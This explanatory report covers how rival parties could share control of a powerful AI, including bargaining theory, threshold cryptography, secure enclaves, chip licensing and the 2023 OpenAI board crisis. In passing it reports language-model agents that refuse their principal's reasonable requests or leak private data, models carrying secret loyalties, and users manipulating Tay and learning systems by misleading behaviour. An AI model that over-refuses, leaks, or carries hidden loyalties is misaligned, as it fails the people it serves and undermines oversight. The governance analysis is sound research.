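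The theorem does not set the starting weights, which are the hardest part of the negotiation. Even a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that each side will also insist on at least what it could get without a deal, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The argument about races is a hopeful extrapolation from the mathematics, and neither paper tested it on real negotiators.

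### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right. Let p be the true probability of a red cake. The bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, a total of 30, while an even split gives them a total of 40. So whatever p is, the bet leaves at least one of them worse off than an even split would.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016, written in 1997) argues that agreement has no moral force when people agree for opposite reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some think their way of life is backward and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others love their way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Because their reasons are opposed, a foreign donor shouldn't treat their unanimity as a case for building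 the bridge.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that is easier to apply. A deal passes if every party prefers it and they would all still prefer it if they shared some single belief. The cake bet fails, but people with different beliefs can make deals that pass. In one of their examples, an inventor is 90 per cent sure that a company will earn $10 million, while an investor puts the chance at 30 per cent. The investor risks $1 million in return for half the profit. Even at 30 per cent, the investor's expected gain is $0.8 million. The inventor, who does not want to risk the money alone, is also better off, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement about the odds.

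Avoiding a dangerous race passes this test as a reason to own an AI jointly, because two equally matched companies that agreed on every probability would still prefer careful sharing to an all-out race. The extra appeal of shifting weights can fail the test.

Parties could make a similar mistake when they design a joint council. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that unanimously adopt a two-thirds voting rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. Two states might likewise welcome a constitution for a joint AI because each expects to get its way under it.

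Critch and Russell require only the rivals to agree to the deal. That is reasonable when the stake is a cake, since adults may bet if they want to, but with a powerful AI the public would bear much of the loss from a bad bet it didn't make. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, mentions two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident. An AI that always acted on its principals' shared preferences would have no reason to object to such a contest between them.

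A designer could instead build an AI with a single set of probabilities, for instance the average of the principals', and fixed weights on their utilities. It would put the chance of a red cake at 50 per cent and split the cake. But both principals would sometimes prefer the same alternative and not get it. Economists have known since 1979 that this conflict is hard to avoid. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts that a group that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must have a dictator if its members' beliefs differ. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this conflict because it never adopts a single set of probabilities.

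### What the loser can do

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and may regret the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the principals still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. If the loser could ruin the cake for both by refusing to accept the result, the bet is worth more than an even split only to someone who thinks the other is more than 74 per cent likely to accept defeat (20 divided by 27).

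Whether the loser of the bet can refuse to honor it depends on who still controls the AI. If no one can stop the AI, it will carry out the bet, but no one can step in if it goes wrong. If each principal has a veto, the loser can use it to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals keep some active control over the AI to later work.

If the loser does accept defeat, shared control can turn into sole control for whichever principal predicted better, even though good forecasting is no evidence of good intentions.

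How far this goes depends on what the principals want. Alice and Bob are willing to bet because each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If half were worth 28, the robot would split the cake even with predictions of 90 and 10 per cent, because giving Alice everything would score only 27. States that strongly feared losing their say would likewise choose a policy that put less of it at risk. They could also agree that neither side's weight may fall below some minimum. This would lower each side's expected utility by its own estimate, but it would preserve a check on the winner and give the loser less reason to break the agreement.

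### Private information and false beliefs

The theorem assumes that both principals know each other's beliefs, know that this knowledge is mutual, and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. If Alice learns that Bob expects a green cake, she should first ask what he knows, and bet against him only if they still disagree afterward.

Mongin gives an example of how an outsider can go badly wrong by taking beliefs at face value. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks the number of white balls drawn is unlikely to be even, because that would require the other to have drawn white too. They agree, but they are both wrong, since the total is two. An AI that averaged their probabilities would make the same mistake, which it could avoid by asking what each had drawn.

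Rivals may not want to share what they know. Critch suggests a trade in which Alice gives up some influence over the machine in return for Bob's evidence. He considers this harder to work out than fallback options, and he has no procedure for it.

Principals may also lie about their beliefs if the robot has to rely on what it is told. In the cake example, Bob could claim that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is then only 0.64, just under two-thirds, so the robot splits the cake. If it is green, Bob still gets all of it. Bob now expects 29 by his real beliefs. Alice has the same incentive to lie.

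| | Bob reports honestly | Bob claims 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports honestly** | 27 each | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice claims 50 per cent** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | 20 each |

Each principal does better by making the false claim, whatever the other does. If both make it, the robot always splits the cake, and the advantage of the theorem disappears. The same pattern occurs in a race, except that here the principals misreport instead of rushing. Critch lists this problem as a limit of his approach and suggests existing research on incentives as a starting point.

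### When honesty about preferences pays

The principals can misstate what they want as well as what they believe. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that nearly every method of making a joint choice has this problem. If a method can lead to three or more outcomes, and people may have any preferences, then either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by lying. For example, a voter whose favorite candidate has no chance of winning often does better to vote for a second choice.

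Two papers from 2020 apply the theorem to AI. They extend the *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to help a person while learning from that person's behaviour what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) gives the robot several people to help. Someone who would act naturally around their own robot may then act misleadingly around a shared one, to steer it towards what they want.

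A thermostat shows how a principal can cheat. Suppose it sets a room to the average of the temperatures two people appear to want. Alice likes 18 degrees and Bob likes 22, so if both are honest they get 20. But if Bob acts as though he wants 26, the average is 22, which is what he likes. Alice can respond by acting as though she wants 10, which lowers the average to 18.

In a simple grid world, Fickinger and colleagues found that a widely used method of learning from behaviour is vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that a computer can quickly find the false behaviour that benefits a principal most, so designers can't count on cheating being too hard to work out.

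They also found that people have less reason to pretend if they must live with the direct results of their behaviour while the robot is learning. If Bob had to spend a month at 26 degrees to mislead the thermostat, he might prefer to be honest. In the model, each outcome is worth a whole number of points to a person, up to some maximum. A person who lies loses at least one point while the robot is learning and can gain at most the maximum later. If the maximum is 10 and people care more than ten times as much about the direct results as about what the robot does afterwards, nobody gains by lying, whatever method the robot uses to combine their wishes.

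Weaker consequences also reduce the incentive to vote strategically. With three voters, three options and a simple vote, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically. If voters also experience the option they vote for, and care about that as much as about the result, the share falls to a ninth.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They could do this because they had nothing to lose by sending the messages, and the researchers argue that the problem would not have arisen if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

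A state telling a powerful joint AI system what it wants has much more at stake in what the system does later than in anything the state does while the system learns. This is the opposite of what the theorem requires for honesty. A long trial period, in which each state had to live under the policies it claimed to favour, would make lying less attractive, but it would also delay the system, and rivals outside the agreement could use the time to catch up.

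### Language models with several users

Developers train most language models to serve one person at a time, but companies now also put them into teams where several people instruct the same model. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 26 models handle this.

In one test, a chief executive tells the model to halt a project while an engineer tells it to continue, and the model must decide which instructions to follow. In another, the model controls access to a salary database that a personnel director may consult but an engineer may not, and some users falsely claim to have permission. In the third, the model schedules a meeting for people who reveal their availability gradually.

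The models could handle all three to some extent. But even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, which typically puts everyone's messages in a single slot for "the user" and reduces all preferences to one score.

These tests measured whether a model obeyed a known ranking, in which the chief executive outranked the engineer. Two governments that jointly owned a system would have equal rank, so someone would have to choose how much weight each one would get. Yang and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their results still matter for joint instruction, because a model that loses track of who outranks whom is unlikely to keep accurate weights for two principals over years of decisions.

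Another line of research assumes that principals will compete for influence. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) models several principals who offer incentives to one language model as it writes. Each principal represents one objective and chooses its incentives in response to what the others offer. The calculation produces a compromise between the objectives that is stable but not necessarily fair or honest.

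### One AI for each principal

The principals could avoid the problem of weights by each having their own AI. Such products already exist, including agents that negotiate customers' bills over the phone. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested whether 13 language models stay loyal to the person they represent while talking to someone with opposing interests. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells such an agent.) In one example, the owner of a used car asks $15,000 but would take $12,000, and the buyer presses the owner's agent to reveal the lower figure.

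Nine of the models failed their principal in at most about 20 per cent of cases. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they were so guarded that they refused the principal's own reasonable requests. Instructions and further training could reduce either leaks or refusals, but reducing one increased the other, so serving even a single principal remains an unsolved problem.

Even perfect loyalty would not guarantee a good result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each principal hands all decisions to its own agent, and the agents then deal with each other. The paper distinguishes *control* (whether each agent acts as its principal would like) from *cooperation* (whether the agents work well together).

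Their introductory example has two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a coast road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the coast road to itself. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score to 3 on the motorway or 0 on the coast road. If the passengers share these preferences, a loyal car always takes the motorway, because that is better for its passenger whatever the other car does. Both passengers then get 3. If one car had taken the coast road, they would have averaged 4, and they could have taken turns using the motorway.

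Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far worse than this. In some games, perfectly loyal and competent agents leave their principals, on average, almost as badly off as any outcome could. The AI race in the opening example has the same structure, since a loyal AI adviser to either company would recommend hurrying.

In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals did better on average when each agent was more competent and shared its own principal's aims, and when the agents had more similar aims and cooperated better. Loyal agents that cooperate perfectly reach a Pareto-optimal result, but it may favour one principal over the other, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give one side's gains against the other's losses.

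A joint AI would handle the two cars easily, since one system would choose both routes. But separate AIs give each principal something to fall back on. If someone planted a secret loyalty in a joint system, both principals would lose their agent, whereas with separate systems one of them would probably still have an AI it could trust. Sourbut and colleagues list commitments, communication, norms and institutions among the ways separate agents might cooperate. Two rivals could therefore keep their own AIs for most purposes and agree on joint rules for the few decisions that endanger them both.

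## Splitting the keys to an AI model among several holders

Two rivals may agree that neither will use a dangerous AI system without the other's consent, but either could break the agreement if it can start the system alone. Cryptography and specialised hardware could prevent this by keeping the system from running until enough of the named parties approve. Cryptographers have known how to split a key since the 1970s, but making a powerful AI system depend on several parties' consent is harder, and by the end of 2026 engineers had done it only in small trials.

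### Recovering a secret from two shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must be unable to open it, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. The paper solves the problem with arithmetic instead of padlocks.

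Suppose the secret is the number 5, and three people will each hold a share, with any two shares enough to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts.

| Holder | 5 + 3x | Share (remainder after division by 11) |
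|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 8 | 8 |
| x = 2 | 11 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 14 | 3 |

Two points determine a line, so two holders can combine their shares to find the secret. For the first two holders, the value changes by −8 from x = 1 to x = 2, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 from the first share gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The second and third holders get the same answer. Their shares differ by 3, and going back two steps from the second share, 0, gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

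One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven remain equally likely. A real key has far too many possible values to guess.

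The scheme can require three shares by using a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Higher powers of x allow any k-of-n approval rule, in which any k of the n shares recover the key. With a 3-of-5 split, the holders can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. One holder can have several shares, which allows unequal voting power. The holders can also replace all the shares without changing the key, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen before the replacement with one stolen after it.

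Each share is as long as the secret, so nobody would split the weights of a large AI model this way. The owner would instead encrypt the weights and split the short key. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, studied a cruder method that gives each party some of the weights. A party with part of a model may be able to retrain the rest. They concluded that this method might be suitable in some settings where training is very expensive.

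### Running a model that nobody can copy

Secret sharing protects a key only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever runs the computer that combines them then has the whole key and can later decrypt the weights alone. Shamir's example is a machine that signs a company's cheques when any three executives insert their cards, which is safe only because the machine destroys the key after each signature. To share control of a running model, the parties need a computer whose operator cannot read what is inside it.

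There are mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data without trusting any machine, but Martic and colleagues considered them far too slow for training large networks. A *secure enclave* is a more practical alternative. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
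2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that operates the computer cannot read it.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software it has loaded. Each party compares this with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to, and sends nothing unless they match.
4. One party sends its model and the other its data. The program runs only after both have approved it.

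The party that hosts the enclave has one special privilege, which is that it can switch the enclave off.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described using such hardware for joint governance of a model as hypothetical. In the same year, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reported a small trial by the software developer OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. The participants tested GPT-2, an old public model used in place of one of Anthropic's own, on five rows of data. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went on moving the files and computing.

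In the 2026 trial, the auditing institute AVERI tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The enclave was meant to keep the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud operator and the chip maker work together against the user. But Google ran both the cloud and the services that signed and verified the enclave's report, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

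The trial also gave AVERI a say over only one test. Google kept its own copy of the weights and could run the model on any other computer without asking anyone.

Enclaves slow computation very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a small language model and almost nothing for a larger one. Manufacturers have achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is a serious weakness if the computers are in a rival state's data centre, where its engineers can take them apart, though it may be acceptable for a bank that rents computers from Google.

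### Chips that need a fresh licence

An enclave protects what a party puts into it, but doesn't stop a model's owner from using other computers. Some researchers therefore want to build the approval rule into AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each controlling an essential function, such as routing data.

Every circuit would start with an allowance of zero. It would generate a random number and send it to whoever had the power to authorise the chip's use. That party would sign the number and return it as a licence. The circuit would check the signature and increase its allowance, which would fall with every operation. The circuit would stop working when the allowance reached zero. Each licence would match only one random number, so nobody could reuse an old licence. A thief would have to defeat most of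 the circuits without damaging the chip, yet 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of the area of Nvidia's H100.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that in such a system, whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the power to govern. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key. They would also have to guard against losing it, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

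*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system. A second processor would share a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and monitor everything that went in or out. It could enforce rules that the parties updated over time, such as requiring several states to approve any large new training run.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor that stores a public key for each of n parties and accepts an update only if it carries valid signatures from at least k of them. One advantage over splitting a single key is that nobody ever puts a whole key together. Each signature also proves who consented. The parties could require more signatures for a complete new set of rules than for a small adjustment.

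All of this is still a proposal. *Technical Options* outlines a development project costing $10 million to $100 million, and designing new chips and replacing old ones takes years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into chips as "largely theoretical".

Companies and governments have made more progress on locating chips. In December 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-checking tool, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia has privately told one of the bill's sponsors that this is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Location checks can expose smuggling, but a chip that passes them still runs without anyone's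 permission.

### Two signatures inside one company

AI companies already use a simple approval rule for their own staff. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls, meaning that an employee needed a second person's approval to access the model weights.

The controls were mainly meant to stop theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's standard at the time did not cover insiders who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Both signatures also come from the same company, and two engineers who report to one chief executive can stop each other from stealing the model but are a weak check on the chief executive.

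Forethought wants security that would hold against even the most senior insiders, and suggests requiring several parties to approve access to any version of a model that lacks safeguards. This would restrain a chief executive only if at least one of the required approvals had to come from someone the chief executive could not dismiss or replace.

### Abuse against deadlock

Requiring more signatures makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an abuse, and a separate 10 per cent chance of being obstructive, meaning that they fail to sign because they have lost their key, are ill, or are holding out for a concession.

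Under a 2-of-3 rule, abuse requires at least two corrupt holders. The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the probability of three is 0.1 per cent, for a total of 2.8 per cent. Two obstructive holders would leave only one willing to sign, so the probability of deadlock is also 2.8 per cent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Probability of abuse | Probability of deadlock |
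|---|---|---|
| Sole holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority of several holders, instead of relying on one, makes both abuse and deadlock less likely. Beyond a majority, each extra signature required makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely, so the best rule depends on how bad abuse would be compared with deadlock. With five holders and these probabilities, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 only if abuse is more than 9 times as bad as deadlock. Unanimity is better still only if abuse is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who expects abuse to mean permanent dictatorship might think it is that much worse, but not if deadlock could also keep the AI from stopping a pandemic.

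These probabilities assume that the holders become corrupt or obstructive independently. If three of the five answer to the same government, and that government has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the 3-of-5 rule is no safer than a sole holder, because the government can supply all three signatures or withhold them. Abuse and deadlock each have a probability of 10 per cent again. If only two answer to it, each probability is 2.8 per cent, about three times what it would be with five independent holders.

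A technical flaw can have the same effect. Suppose all five holders keep their keys in the same kind of device, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder can break into all five devices. The probability of abuse under the 3-of-5 rule would then rise to 5.8 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to 5 per cent, and the probability of deadlock would still be 41 per cent. Making the holders more different would help much more than requiring more signatures.

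Powerful states may insist on unanimity anyway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the report by Petrie and colleagues, predicts that each major state will want a veto over new rules for AI chips. Without one, the other states could agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by that state, or forced that state to share its technology.

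### Many to start, one to stop

Starting an AI system can require more signatures than stopping it. For example, three of five holders might have to agree to start it, while any one of them could stop it. Three corrupt holders could then begin an abuse, but either of the other two could stop it once they noticed. If all five can see what the system is doing, a lasting abuse requires all five to be corrupt, which lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.001 per cent. The rule cannot undo harm done before someone stops the system, so it works better against a slow abuse, such as mass surveillance, than against an attack that takes minutes.

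The drawback is a 41 per cent chance that at least one holder will obstruct the system, as high as under unanimity. Unlike under unanimity, though, an absent holder doesn't block anything. If half of the obstruction comes from lost keys and illness and half from deliberate refusal, the chance of a stoppage falls to about 23 per cent. A holder could still commit extortion by threatening to stop the system, as Critch and Krueger warn.

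One way to limit that threat is to have a single holder's stop expire after, say, a week unless two others confirm it. A holder with a real concern would have a week to persuade them, and one who wanted a concession could do less damage. The holders would also need a rule against repeating the same stop every week.

If a licence expires unless every holder renews it, one missing signature shuts the system down. If five holders must all sign a renewal every three months, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to do so each time, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in a year. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could also deliberately refuse to sign, which would disable everybody else's.

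*International Security Applications* therefore suggests requiring every approver to sign new rules but letting a majority extend the old ones, so that the chips keep working under the old rules if the approvers disagree. But with only three approvers, two could make demands of the third by threatening not to extend the old rules. A majority could also accept stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre.

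Requiring everyone to approve new rules can make AI less safe, because a single party can block a new safety limit. The party most willing to take risks then sets the limit for all of them. Designers have to decide what happens when the parties fail to agree. A veto favours caution if the chips stop by default, but it can favour recklessness if they keep running under the old rules.

The same report considers accepting that any one approver could stop all the chips used in AI research. Chips that run existing systems would instead fall back on basic rules that permit ordinary use, so a veto could halt the development of more powerful AI without cutting off a hospital's access to existing systems. According to the report, this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

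### What a split key cannot control

Whoever trains a model has the weights before anyone encrypts them and splits the key. They could make a copy at that point without anyone's permission, and no cryptographic method can prove that no copy exists. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, which makes a large model slow to copy and a theft easier to notice, but the company itself controls those limits.

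Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger protection, in which chips encrypt a model before it leaves them, so that only other approved chips can run it. This would protect models trained on such chips from the start, but not existing models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips without the controls will remain in use for years.

The location of the holders matters as much as their number. If five competing companies are in one country, their government could order all of them to sign. A foreign holder would prevent this only if the government could not bypass the controls on computers in its own territory. Even a tamper-proof system would not permanently bind a state that can make advanced chips, because the state could build new ones without the controls. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit. The approval rule would still give other states some warning, because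 replacing so many chips takes time.

Retraining creates another gap, because a fingerprint identifies one exact set of weights. Technical staff often retrain models slightly during research, and Forethought warns that any such change could make a model act against its original rules. If a changed model needs no new approval, the holders have in effect approved something they have never seen. If every version needs approval and each takes 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, fifty versions a week would take each holder about 23 hours, and the holders would probably start to sign without checking.

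The key holders may also approve something harmful after careful review, such as a model with a secret loyalty they failed to detect. A chip's computations also don't reveal what the user intends to do with the results. When an AI system searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

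## The OpenAI board in November 2023

AI companies have so far divided control mostly by giving one body the legal right to overrule another. The best-known test of such a right came at OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The directors had *formal power*, the legal right to decide, but lacked *actual power*, the ability to get other people to act on the decision.

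### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit to raise money. Investors could earn a limited profit but could not elect the company's directors. By 2023 Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

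The nonprofit's six-member board governed all of OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked there. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside and owned no shares in the company, so they would lose no money by slowing it down.

Any four of the six directors could dismiss Altman, the chief executive. This was a strong formal check, but the company depended on investors' money and the work of about 770 employees, and the board could not make either group stay.

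### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He quit the same day, and three others followed, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

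Over the weekend, the remaining executives urged the board to resign, and Altman negotiated to return. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, led the effort to reinstate him. The talks failed, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, with colleagues from OpenAI. OpenAI's staff then published a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate both men. Tech Monitor (2023) counted 505 signatures at first, including those of Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Murati. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 by afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 staff, or 97 per cent, by the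 end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories also accused the board of telling executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit whose duty is to humanity might rightly prefer having no company to having a dangerous one. But the employees had no reason to share that preference, and the board had not told them of any danger.

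According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up the following year.

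The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back, so the firm's conclusions about him deserve some caution.

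Whether the board could act matters more here than whether it was right. The directors gave up a power they still legally had. No court or shareholder had overruled them, and three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal after Sutskever changed sides.

### Why the check failed

The simplest explanation is that the board never made its case. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details, and even the new chief executive the board had chosen wanted to see the evidence. Toner gave some details in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Taylor replied that the company was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the outside review. Some of the staff might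 have hesitated if the board had given Toner's details on the first day.

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever he had done. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. This makes the number of signatures hard to interpret. Employees' shares would lose most of their value if most of their colleagues left, so refusing to sign looked riskier as more people signed. The 242 people who signed after the first 505 may have done so out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their savings or reluctance to stand out.

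Signing the letter also committed the staff to nothing, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*).

Microsoft made the threat believable. Several hundred researchers could not ordinarily leave together and continue the same work, because they would need an employer with enough money and computers. Microsoft had both, already supplied OpenAI's computing, and held a licence to much of its technology. According to the letter, it had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. The board could therefore keep control of OpenAI and still lose nearly everything it was supposed to oversee.

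The directors also depended on the people they were meant to oversee. They had no staff of their own and learned about the company largely from its executives. Sutskever testified under oath in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and that many of its screenshots had come from Murati. The board may have kept quiet partly because publishing that evidence might have exposed its sources. The same executives had to run the company after the dismissal, and within three days both had signed the letter opposing the dismissal.

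These explanations are hard to separate because all four causes were present in a single crisis. The board's silence was a mistake that other directors could avoid. It probably lost the board the support of people who could have been persuaded, but a better statement would not have changed what the shares were worth or whom Microsoft could hire. The board's dependence on staff who could easily find work elsewhere looks like the deeper cause. Replacing a chief executive works only if staff keep working for the successor, and almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

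A board needs less cooperation from staff to veto a single act than to dismiss a chief executive. If it forbids the release of a model, the staff only have to refrain from releasing it. They can still threaten to leave, but the decision doesn't immediately stop the company from working. Such a veto may therefore survive a conflict in which the power of dismissal would not, at least if the staff don't care enough about the release to resign en masse.

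### If AI had done the employees' work

Forethought and 80,000 Hours say that employees' ability to leave restrains the head of an AI company, and that this restraint would weaken if AI replaced the employees. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in order to protect the chief executive from the board. If AI systems had been doing their work, their letter would have put little pressure on the board, and Microsoft could not have rebuilt OpenAI by hiring them.

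The outcome would then have depended on whose instructions the systems followed. If they accepted the board as the highest authority, Altman's dismissal would have taken effect as soon as the directors announced it. Three or four people would have had complete control of the company, and employees could not have corrected a mistake by resisting. If the systems obeyed the chief executive, dismissing him might have changed nothing, even if every employee sided with the board.

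Control of computers would also matter more if AIs made up the workforce. Microsoft had influence because it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. It could not have hired away an AI workforce, but it might have been able to switch one off if the AI ran in its data centres.

A company could adopt a rule in advance that several directors must sign off before anyone changes whom its internal AI systems obey, or before a dismissed executive regains access to them. OpenAI's directors had to persuade hundreds of people over one weekend, and such a rule would have made that unnecessary. The rule would make a sound board much stronger, but it would also make a captured board much more dangerous.

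### The 2025 recapitalisation

In 2024 OpenAI proposed another change to its structure, which would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, supervise charities, so both had to allow the change. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

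A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had given up the most disputed part of its restructuring plan. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

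Both officials announced in October 2025 that they would not oppose this version, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) summarised. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
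- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
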